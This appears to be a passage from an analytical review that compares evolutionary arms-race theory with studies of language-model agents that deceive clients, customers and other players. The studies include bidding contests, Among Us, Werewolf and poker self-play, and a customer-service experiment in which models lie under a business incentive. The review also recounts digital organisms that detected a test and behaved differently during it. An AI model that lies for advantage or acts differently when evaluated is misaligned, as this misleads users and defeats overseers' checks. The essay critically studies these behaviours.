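*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) claims that deception emerges among competing language models as an evolutionarily stable strategy. In the experiment, two agents bid for a client's job in 50 scenarios. Each bidder has a private profile listing its real skills, costs and schedule, but the client knows only what the bidders say. One client, for example, needs an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. The first bidder is cheap enough but needs 21 days, while the second can finish in 10 days but charges at least $6,500. An honest bidder would have to admit it can't meet one of the requirements. An auditor that can see the profiles counts the false claims.

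After a session, one of the two bidders reviews what happened and rewrites its own instructions, but its neural network does not change. Ying and colleagues used three versions of this step. In the neutral version, the agent reflects on why it won or lost. Of the other two, one adds advice to win honestly and the other adds advice to deceive whenever that helps. The table shows six models before and after one revision, in runs where the bidding instructions did not mention deception.

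| Model | Bids won | Sessions with a falsehood | False claims per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 3.6 → 3.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 3.0 → 3.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 3.5 → 3.8 |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 3.5 → 3.9 |
| Grok-4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 3.3 → 3.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 3.1 → 3.5 |

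Every model already made false claims in at least 84 per cent of sessions, so deception did not emerge here. On average, the models won more than six times as many bids after the revision but made only about 10 per cent more false claims, so more lying can't explain most of the gain. In a second set of runs, the instructions explicitly allowed deception. Grok-4's wins rose from 10 to 42 per cent of bids, while the share of its sessions with a falsehood stayed at 90 per cent. GPT-5's wins rose from 8 to 46 per cent, while its share of sessions with a falsehood fell slightly, from 98 to 96 per cent. The bidders may have learned to tell more useful lies, or they may have learned what this client was instructed to check, which was whether each bidder had explicitly promised to meet the requirements and sounded reliable.

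The win rates are hard to interpret. The figures before revision come from contests in which each bidder made a single proposal, while the revision procedure uses sessions of five turns, so part of the apparent improvement may come from the change of format. The client had to name one of the two bidders as the winner, so their win rates should add up to 100 per cent. They do in contests with several turns, but in the single-proposal contests neither bidder ever won more than 12 per cent of the time. The measures of deception are also inconsistent. Under the formulas in *Evolving Deception*, the share of sessions with a falsehood must equal the share of turns with one when each session has one turn, but Qwen's single-turn results are 88 per cent of sessions and 52 per cent of turns.

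### Is deceptive bidding evolutionarily stable?

Ying and colleagues report no test of evolutionary stability, which would have required putting a few honest bidders among deceptive ones to see whether the honest bidders lost. They revised one bidder and left its opponent unchanged. That opponent also made false claims in at least 84 per cent of single-turn sessions, so most of the contests matched two deceivers.

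Advising agents to be honest when they revised their strategies did not make them honest either. In a smaller experiment with three models and ten scenarios, Gemini won every bid after receiving this advice. But Gemini and Kimi still made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, more than the roughly 3.7 that agents made after neutral revision. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as a sign that honesty requires more intense rhetoric, but their measure counts false claims. The best evidence that deception gives an advantage comes from a test in which strategies developed in one scenario were used in nine new ones. Qwen won all of these bids with a strategy developed under the advice to deceive, and 67 per cent with one developed under the advice to be honest.

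A simple calculation shows what stability would depend on. Suppose the client always chooses one of two bidders, and two bidders of the same kind each win half the time. When an honest bidder meets a deceptive one, the client notices the deception with probability *c* and chooses the honest bidder, and otherwise chooses the deceiver. If a share *d* of all bidders deceive, honest bidders win with probability

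(1 − *d*)/2 + *dc*,

and deceivers win with probability (1 − *d*)(1 − *c*) + *d*/2. The difference is *c* − 1/2, whatever the value of *d*. Deception therefore takes over if clients miss more than half of the lies, and honesty takes over if they catch more than half. A lasting mixture of the two would require clients that become more watchful as lying becomes more common.

The client in the experiment could not become more watchful, because it never saw the private profiles, never found out whether a winner kept its promises, and did not learn from one session to the next. Even a proper invasion test would therefore have shown only that lying works against a client that can't learn, which is a much weaker result than showing that lying is stable in a population where both sides adapt.

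GPT-4o served as both client and auditor, so the kind of claim it tends to misread could win the bid and then pass the audit. This is less of a concern because two human experts checked 50 sessions and agreed with 96 per cent of the client's choices and with most of the auditor's judgements about individual turns.

### Training crewmates and impostors together

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which both deceivers and detectors learned. It uses a version of *Among Us* in which four crewmates and one impostor move between a few rooms. Crewmates win by completing their tasks or voting out the impostor. When someone reports a body, each player speaks twice and then everyone votes. The players are small language models with 1.5 billion parameters, and reinforcement learning updates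 their weights.

Winning or losing gives a player little information about whether a particular remark helped, so the researchers added two other training signals. Crewmates learned to listen by predicting who the impostor was after each message and then receiving the correct answer. They learned to speak by earning a reward whenever a message raised the other crewmates' confidence in that answer. If *B* is the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates assign to the real impostor, the reward for a message is

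*B* after the message − *B* before it.

If three crewmates each moved from 25 to 40 per cent, the speaker received a reward of 0.45. An impostor received −0.45 for the same shift, so the program directly rewarded impostors for misleading others, much as Aitchison and colleagues had rewarded the red soldier.

Before training, crewmates won less than 20 per cent of games. Crewmates trained with both extra signals won twice as often as those trained only on winning, losing and completing tasks. The researchers then trained crewmates and impostors in turn, each against earlier versions of the other. After a few rounds, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51 and 56 per cent in three runs. Most of their improvement came in the first round, and impostors trained specifically to beat them could not reduce their win rate much afterwards.

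The detectors therefore improved more than the deceivers, but the comparison was uneven because crewmates were told the right answer during training and helped one another. The win rate depends on tasks and killings as well as talk.

Impostors learned to accuse whoever accused them and to copy the way crewmates spoke, which sometimes fooled crewmates who had not seen the murder. But untrained impostors also did this to a lesser degree when they faced strong crewmates. Sarkar and colleagues suggest these impostors were imitating the players who had spoken before them. Training seems to have strengthened a tendency the model already had.

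The crewmates' own lies are more likely to have been learned. Crewmates often made up evidence against the real impostor because it was convincing. By contrast, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found that off-the-shelf models almost never lied as crewmates. The two studies used very different models, so the comparison is only suggestive, but Sarkar and colleagues' reward does give crewmates a reason to say whatever persuades. This deception doesn't fit the usual arms race, because the listeners benefit from it too.

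Sarkar and colleagues also found that when all the crewmates learned at the same time, they sometimes defended themselves against deception by not speaking. Only the impostor then spoke, and everyone voted against whoever spoke. The crewmates won nearly every game this way in the first round of training, though an impostor that understood the convention could have kept quiet too. The researchers had to prevent this by keeping one crewmate's behaviour fixed, so nobody knows how the impostors would have responded. Noble's models of animal signalling had also suggested that communication may disappear when interests conflict, but the receivers in those models ignored signals, whereas these crewmates voted against anyone who sent one.

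### Better deceivers, but not better detectors?

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso compared models without training any of them on the game. They ran 2,054 games between 18 models popular in April 2025, with five crewmates and two impostors in each game. Each model received separate Elo ratings as an impostor and as a crewmate. Models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning on other tasks, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were much better impostors than the rest, but hardly better crewmates than smaller or simpler models.

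Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that progress in AI improves deception more than its detection. Part of this gap may come from how they measured it. Each game had five crewmates and two impostors, played by a random mix of models, so a single crewmate had less influence on the result than a single impostor. That would make good and bad detectors look more alike. In a separate comparison that pitted two models against each other, Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, did better as an impostor, and Phi-4, with 15 billion, did better as a crewmate. This agrees with the larger experiment, but it is only one pair of models.

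Neither side learned while playing *Among Us*, so even a real gap would show only that general training helps more with one role than the other, not that there had been an arms race. One possible reason is that impostors benefit from planning ahead, whereas crewmates often have too little evidence for better reasoning to help. According to the review of earlier work in *Lies We Can See* (2026), a 2023 study of Hoodwinked, a similar game, found that stronger models deceived better mainly because they were more persuasive in discussion, not because they acted differently.

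The same review reports that *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) found that language models playing *Among Us* equivocated, concealing information without stating anything false, much more often than they told outright lies. Economic models of cheap talk also predict that conflicting interests make messages vague, though the language models could have learned to equivocate from people.

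Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to train language agents for Werewolf, in which a few hidden werewolves try to persuade the villagers to eliminate one another. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes these agents as built to win by communicating strategically and working out hidden roles. A player may be a werewolf in one game and a villager in the next, so an overall win rate would combine progress at deceiving with progress at detecting deception. Measuring them separately would require a win rate for each role against fixed opponents.

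### Self-play in Kuhn poker

To find out whether playing games improves reasoning in general, Liu and colleagues trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a trading game and Kuhn poker, the three-card game whose equilibrium is known exactly. After 400 training steps, the average score of a four-billion-parameter model on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34 to 44.5 per cent.

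*SPIRAL* reports win rates but not how often the model bluffed. Bluffs would have been easy to count, since a bet with a jack is always a bluff in this game, and their share of all bets could have been compared with the correct share at equilibrium. In one sample of the trained model's reasoning, the model considers betting with a jack because this might exploit an opponent who calls aggressively. That reasoning is mistaken, because a bluff with a jack wins only if the opponent folds. A single sample is little evidence of how the model usually played, but it shows that a model can bluff without understanding when bluffing works.

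The model did get better at winning. It won 22 per cent of its poker games against a fixed opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash, before training and 54 per cent after training on all three games. But a player that chose at random won 31 per cent, so part of the improvement may have come from learning the basics of the game.

Liu and colleagues also matched the model against the version from 16 steps earlier. It won 52.3 per cent of games near the start of training and 50.9 per cent near the end. These narrow wins could reflect slow progress, chance or cycling. Only matches against much older versions could rule out cycling.

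They included a control that the hide-and-seek experiment lacked, an opponent that never changed. A model trained on Kuhn poker against a fixed Gemini model scored 33.4 per cent on the reasoning tests, slightly less than before training. A model trained on the same game by self-play scored 43.4 per cent. A changing opponent therefore led to broader learning, as the arms-race idea suggests. However, the improvement was in mathematics and reasoning, and nobody measured whether it extended to deception.

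In self-play a single network played both sides, so each game rewarded it in one role and penalised it in the other. Dawkins and Krebs had anticipated this kind of problem for opponents that share a gene pool. To deal with it, the researchers kept a running average of results for each role in each game and rewarded the network only for doing better than that average. Without these separate averages, training became unstable and the network eventually stopped writing out its reasoning.

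### Checking what the model knew

A language model may make a false statement by mistake, but ignorance is unlikely in the bidding experiment, because each bidder's instructions contain its true profile. Ying and colleagues also asked agents afterwards whether they had deceived anyone. After neutral revision, the agents admitted every deception that the auditor had found. After revision that encouraged deception, Gemini admitted 67 per cent and Qwen 70 per cent. Ying and colleagues consider the failure to admit the rest a form of self-deception, but agents that have just been encouraged to deceive may instead be lying in their answers.

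*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) avoids this problem by first checking what the model knows. It uses 112 customer-service cases based on real laws and company policies. In 64 of them, the company owes the customer something, such as a refund. Before the conversation, the model answers a neutral question about what the customer is entitled to, and the researchers score only the cases it gets right. The model then serves the customer under a private instruction that gives it a business reason to refuse but doesn't mention lying.

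Across 18 models, the share of cases in which a model lied under this incentive ranged from 0 to 54 per cent. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in just over half of cases. Without the incentive, none of the models with reported results lied in more than about 2 per cent of cases. An explicit instruction to lie raised the rate for Gemini-2.5-Flash from about 12 to 87 per cent. A model's ability to lie is therefore a poor guide to whether it will lie when lying is merely useful. Models also differ greatly in how often they lie before any competition begins.

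The preliminary question establishes only that the model knows what the customer is owed, so a model that then mentions a nonexistent fee or deadline might be mistaken rather than lying. When the researchers counted only the lies in conversations where the model never mentioned what the customer was owed, the average rate of lying fell from 22 to 15 per cent.

Studies of hidden-role games can also easily confuse a player's role with whether it is lying. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity, and these were very good at recognising deception in *Among Us*. But deceptive players were nearly always impostors, so a classifier could do well just by recognising the role. *Telling FIBS* (2026) separates the two with a set of about 6,500 statements from the game, which includes honest statements by impostors and lies by crewmates. Another model judges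 each statement against what the player knew. Crewmates lied so rarely that the researchers had to instruct models to produce all 1,616 of these lies.

### Which of the five predictions could these studies test?

Sarkar and colleagues came closest to testing escalation, since both sides learned. Their runs suggest a short arms race that the crewmates, who had to detect the impostor, did not lose. To confirm this, researchers would have to match crewmates from late in training against impostors from early in training, and vice versa. They would also have to measure separately how well crewmates identified the impostor and how often crewmates won by finishing their tasks. The same matches could reveal cycling, which none of these studies tested.

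The customer-service experiment provides some evidence on whether deception settles at a rate that depends on the receivers. Its customers began with high, medium or low trust, and trusting customers checked claims less often. Sceptical customers caught 72 per cent of the lies told by the 11 models that lied most, while trusting customers caught 32 per cent. Yet models lied in about a quarter of cases at all three levels of trust. If the rate depended on the receivers, models should have lied less to customers who were likely to catch them. But the models did not learn from being caught, so their rate of lying came from earlier training and could not adjust to the customers.

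The researchers trained some models further against this customer, whose network stayed fixed. Rewarding honest behaviour made the models lie less often under the business incentive. Rewarding lies did not clearly make them lie more often, but the lies they told without an incentive succeeded more often. Deception can apparently become more effective without becoming more frequent, so a future test of stable deception should also measure how often lies succeed.

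No study varied what each side stood to lose, so the life-dinner principle remains untested. There is slightly more evidence on the prediction that deception and mind-reading grow together. Across the 18 models in *Among Us*, skill at deceiving rose without a matching rise in skill at detecting, which counts against the prediction if the ratings are fair to crewmates. Sarkar and colleagues could have tested it more directly, because they trained only some of their crewmates to predict the impostor, but they compared both groups against the same fixed impostor. If they had trained a separate impostor against each group, the impostors' messages would have shown whether better listeners drive impostors to lie more skilfully.

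## How far can trained agents stand in for evolving animals?

Testing a theory about animals on trained agents makes sense only if training resembles evolution in the ways that matter to an arms race. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) argue that it does in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*. They imagine someone placing black stones on an empty Go board to surround as much territory as possible. Once she discovers that the best she can do is line the edge of the board, she has nothing left to learn. If a second player adds white stones, each player's progress becomes a new problem for the other, and people have kept playing this game for millennia.

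### What training and evolution have in common

Leibo and colleagues call anything that adapts an "adaptive unit", whether it is a species, a learning agent or a human society. A challenge is any change in how well one policy does compared with others. A unit that always does what currently works best will still try new things, because what works best keeps changing. An autocurriculum is the resulting sequence of challenges. The argument requires only that units keep what works and drop what stops working, so it applies to natural selection as well as to reinforcement learning.

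An exogenous challenge comes from a rival at the same level, and an arms race between predator and prey is a series of such challenges. An endogenous challenge comes from conflict among the parts of a unit, such as cancer cells that multiply at the body's expense or herders who overgraze a shared pasture. The herders can agree to punish anyone who overgrazes, but each would then rather leave the punishing to others, which is a new challenge. The Diplomacy agents that punished cheats had the same difficulty.

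Competition between learners doesn't necessarily produce steady progress. Leibo and colleagues warn that in games like rock-paper-scissors, the same challenges keep returning, and learners that forget old strategies become vulnerable to them again. Their argument justifies comparing how agents and animals respond to one another, but it gives no reason to expect an escalating arms race in either.

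### Why better prey need not lead to better predators

Dawkins and Krebs expected runaway escalation when each side's adaptation provokes a counter-adaptation. In 1986 the ecologist Peter Abrams objected that mathematical models of predators and prey do not support this as a general rule. He subtitled his paper "the failure of the arms race analogy". Schluter's university lecture *Predator-prey coevolution* lists it alongside Dawkins and Krebs's paper.

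A small model shows how the analogy can fail. Suppose a predator with hunting ability *x* obtains food at a rate *xvN*, where *N* is the number of prey and *v* is how easy each one is to catch. Maintaining this ability uses up food at a rate *kx*². The predator's net gain,

*xvN* − *kx*²,

is greatest when *x* = *vN*/(2*k*). If prey become twice as hard to catch and their number stays the same, the best hunting ability is half what it was. Each unit of ability now brings in less food but is just as expensive to maintain, so selection favours weaker predators.

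In nature, the number of prey would not stay the same. Predators that catch less become rarer, and prey multiply. Let *D* be the net gain a predator needs to replace itself with one offspring. Populations are steady when *xvN* − *kx*² = *D*, and combining this with the best hunting ability gives

*x* = √(*D*/*k*).

The ease of catching prey, *v*, has dropped out. Prey numbers rise until they offset the prey's better escapes, and predators return to their previous ability. Neither version of the model produces a lasting counter-adaptation by the predators.

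The result depends on *k*, the ongoing penalty for greater ability, and on how the two traits combine. If *k* is zero, greater ability always brings in more food, so predators keep improving however good the prey are. If the faster animal wins, faster prey can make extra speed more valuable to a predator. Abrams's objection therefore doesn't rule out arms races, but they need particular conditions.

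Biologists call it a trade-off when improving one trait worsens another. *Dynamical trade-offs arise from antagonistic coevolution and decrease intraspecific diversity* gives the examples of prey that grow less because they invest in defence, and predators that grow less because they invest in attack. Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, tested how food supply affects coevolution. They again used the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and its virus, and gave six populations plentiful nutrients and six others few. They froze samples during the experiment, then tested 120 viruses against 120 bacteria from each population.

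In five of the six well-fed populations, viruses infected bacteria from the past more easily than bacteria from the future, as escalation predicts. Only two of the six poorly fed populations showed this pattern. In three others, resistance and infectivity rose and fell without a lasting trend. According to the researchers' model, resistance reduces the bacteria's fitness more when nutrients are scarce, and it is also less useful because smaller populations of bacteria and viruses meet less often.

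Wild animals do not always match their enemies either. Some newts contain the poison tetrodotoxin, and snakes that eat them have evolved resistance to it. Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie (2008), in *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution*, compared the newts' toxicity with the snakes' resistance across their shared range. Toxicity and resistance were mismatched in over a third of the samples, and selection was not strongest where the newts were most toxic and the snakes most resistant.

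### Differences in how agents learn

Mutations are random, and selection can only keep or discard them. A gradient update instead estimates, for every connection in a network, which small change would increase reward. This difference affects how fast agents respond, but not which strategies beat which. In the two-place hiding game, larger steps made the players spiral outwards faster, so rapid learning can exaggerate cycling.

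Gradient learners can also get stuck where evolution would not. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with self-copying programs that could evolve to perform logical operations. The most complex operation evolved in about half of the populations. Some lineages reached it through harmful mutations, including two that cut fitness in half. An agent that improves by small steps is unlikely to take such a route. When one side in an arms race between trained agents stops responding, the prediction of escalation may seem to fail only because of the learning method.

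Mutation also keeps bringing back rare types, as it did with the signalling robots that lit up near food. A gradient learner may stop trying a signal that doesn't increase its reward unless its designer adds randomness. Deception or honesty could therefore die out in training even though a little of it would persist in nature.

When one network plays both liar and detector, whatever it learns about lying can also help it detect lies. This mostly affects the prediction that deception and mind-reading grow together. A cuckoo's genes give no such help to its host. The problem is smaller for deception within a species, since a bluffing crab and the rival it threatens draw on the same gene pool. Hide-and-seek agents with separate networks went through the same phases more slowly, but that game involved little deception. Many training programs also judge an agent's actions using information hidden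 from the agent, such as the positions of unseen objects or the true roles of players. Animals never get this kind of feedback, so trained detectors may improve more easily than animals do.

Training against stored past opponents can reduce the cycling that arms-race theory predicts, as it did for the robots trained against an archive. Leibo and colleagues propose that humans escape such cycles because their exceptionally long cultural memory lets innovations accumulate, an advantage other animals lack. If they are right, an agent that trains against its whole history is a better model of a human culture than of an animal species.

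### Differences in what the contest costs

Most designers give both sides about the same amount of training and make the penalty for losing equal to the reward for winning. This removes the unequal penalty for failure, which McLean and colleagues explain is the basis of the life-dinner principle. So if attackers and defenders do equally well in such an experiment, that is not evidence against the principle.

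Trained populations can't die out either. *Phage therapy for Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a review of viruses that attack bacteria, suggests that an arms race would reduce fitness so much that one side would very probably go extinct. In training, the losing side keeps its numbers and gets another chance to learn. This makes races last longer than they might in nature and rules out extinction, one of the four outcomes that Dawkins and Krebs described.

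An agent usually needs no extra computation to run a more complex strategy, because a network of fixed size does the same amount whether it is following a simple rule or working out what its opponent believes. In the predator model, this corresponds to setting *k* to zero. *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites* notes that escalation could in principle continue indefinitely, but that growing losses of fitness and physical limits may stop it. Without such losses, training is biased towards escalation and deeper mind-reading.

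Penalising complexity can change what evolves. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, describes an experiment in which Clune and colleagues evolved networks to recognise patterns on an artificial retina of eight pixels. Selection for accuracy alone produced networks without separate modules, which adapted slowly to new tasks. When selection also favoured fewer connections, the networks became modular and adapted faster. None of the experiments covered so far has penalised competing deceivers and detectors for the complexity of their networks.

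Growing complexity is not by itself evidence of an arms race. Lehman and colleagues describe programs that evolved without an opponent and still kept getting longer, although most of the added code did nothing. The useless code protected the programs because it made a random change less likely to hit something important.

### Differences in surroundings, starting point and duration

An agent's environment usually keeps the same objects, rules and rewards throughout training, and the designer decides which agents meet. In nature, food supply and contact between enemies vary, and both affect the course of an arms race. Gómez, Ashby and Buckling (2015), in *Population mixing promotes arms race host–parasite coevolution*, found that mixing made escalation more likely. Training that matches agents at random also mixes them thoroughly, so it may favour escalation.

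Laboratory biology has a similar bias. According to *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales*, time-shift tests on bacteria and viruses reveal arms races more often in the laboratory than a study of horse chestnut leaves would suggest. Viruses on the leaves were best at infecting bacteria from the recent past and worse with those from four months earlier. Any mismatch between trained agents and wild animals may therefore come from the agents' simple surroundings rather than from the use of computers.

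Human data mostly distort tests of the predictions about stable deception and mind-reading. AlphaStar, Cicero and the language-model agents all learned from people before they competed, so their initial rate of lying reflects human habits and their designers' choices rather than a balance between senders and receivers. A language model may also be good at both deceiving and mind-reading because human writing contains many examples of both, even if neither skill caused the other to improve.

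Finally, the experimenter decides when training stops. *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (2011) describes arms races as typical of short-term studies, so escalation in a short training run may also be temporary. Stopping early can also make a temporary plateau in the rate of deception look stable.

Real arms races can also be short. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* describes early experiments in which coevolution stopped after half a cycle to one and a half cycles of new resistance followed by new infectivity. The bacteria had evolved resistance that the viruses could not overcome. The hiders that locked every box may have reached a similar end, but theirs depended on rules written by a designer rather than on the laws of chemistry.

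### Which runs get reported

Researchers are more likely to write about agents that ride on boxes than about agents that wander around for a billion steps. Lehman and colleagues say that academic papers conventionally present the final, successful experiments as though they were the only ones. Published papers therefore overrepresent escalation and ingenious deception relative to runs in which agents got stuck or ignored one another.

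Lehman and colleagues' own collection illustrates the problem. They asked researchers on mailing lists for surprising stories about digital evolution, which had mostly been passed on by word of mouth. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. In one, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so his system tested each mutant separately and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the test and stop copying during it, which Lehman and colleagues compare to playing dead in front of a predator.

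When Ofria made the test resemble normal conditions, the programs began to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that skipped them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. He finally stopped them by tracking how fast each lineage copied itself and deleting any program that outpaced its ancestors.

This is functional deception, since the programs' behaviour in the test led the system to keep mutants that it should have deleted. It is also an arms race of sorts, although a person devised one side's countermeasures. The story is good evidence that selection can produce deception without an intention to deceive, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Lehman and colleagues conclude from the number and variety of their anecdotes that surprises are common in digital evolution. That conclusion is too strong, because nobody counted the uneventful experiments.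 Lehman and colleagues do suggest surveying researchers to find out how often surprises occur.

Even a rare strategy is likely to appear in some run if enough groups train agents. If a strategy appears in 5 per cent of runs and 20 research groups each do three runs, the chance that at least one group sees it is 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 95 per cent. If only the groups that see it publish, the strategy will look typical.

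Small numbers of runs are a problem even when researchers report all of them. A behaviour that appears in three runs out of three could still have a true frequency of only 37 per cent, because at that frequency it would appear in all three about one time in 20. The ten *Hidden Agenda* runs ended in three different ways, which occurred two, three and five times. A random sample of three of those runs would have a 75 per cent chance of missing at least one of the endings.

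Researchers in this field have published some unexciting results. The red soldier did not learn to deceive without a bonus, and most of the selfish bargainers' messages repeated a single symbol. Such results deserve extra weight because they are less likely to be published than dramatic ones.

### What trained agents can offer

Biologists can freeze microbes and later revive them to face enemies from another period, but they can't do this with cuckoos. They also can't set exact payoffs for a cuckoo or record everything it observes. Researchers routinely do all three with trained agents. Winfield cites an earlier argument that complete control over evolution lets researchers identify which selective pressure caused which trait.

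Agents are most useful where a theory makes an exact prediction. Hamilton's rule predicts that helping a relative will evolve if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by how closely related the two are, exceeds the loss to the helper. Waibel, Floreano and Keller tested this with small robots that pushed food tokens to a nest. One robot could push a light token, but heavy tokens took several. Unrelated robots evolved to push the light tokens, which benefited each robot most, while related robots evolved to help with the heavy ones at a loss to themselves. Winfield reports that the results confirmed the rule quantitatively, although the robots did not represent any particular animal.

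Rerunning a simulation can also help separate chance from an underlying cause. Lehman and colleagues describe simulated organisms that could release a substance that helped their neighbours. The researchers let this behaviour evolve while it did little harm to the organism releasing the substance, then increased the harm. Most populations soon stopped helping, but some continued, and the same ones continued when this stage was repeated many times from the same starting populations. They did so because their genes for helping often overlapped with genes they needed to survive, so mutations that removed one would usually damage the other.

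Experimenters could study the differences between training and evolution in the same way. They could take saved deceivers and detectors, continue training them with and without a penalty for complexity, and repeat the comparison with separate networks or without stored opponents. If a race escalated only without the penalty, that result would support Abrams's objection more than the arms-race analogy. Human data are harder to remove, because a language model needs human writing to learn the language it uses to lie.
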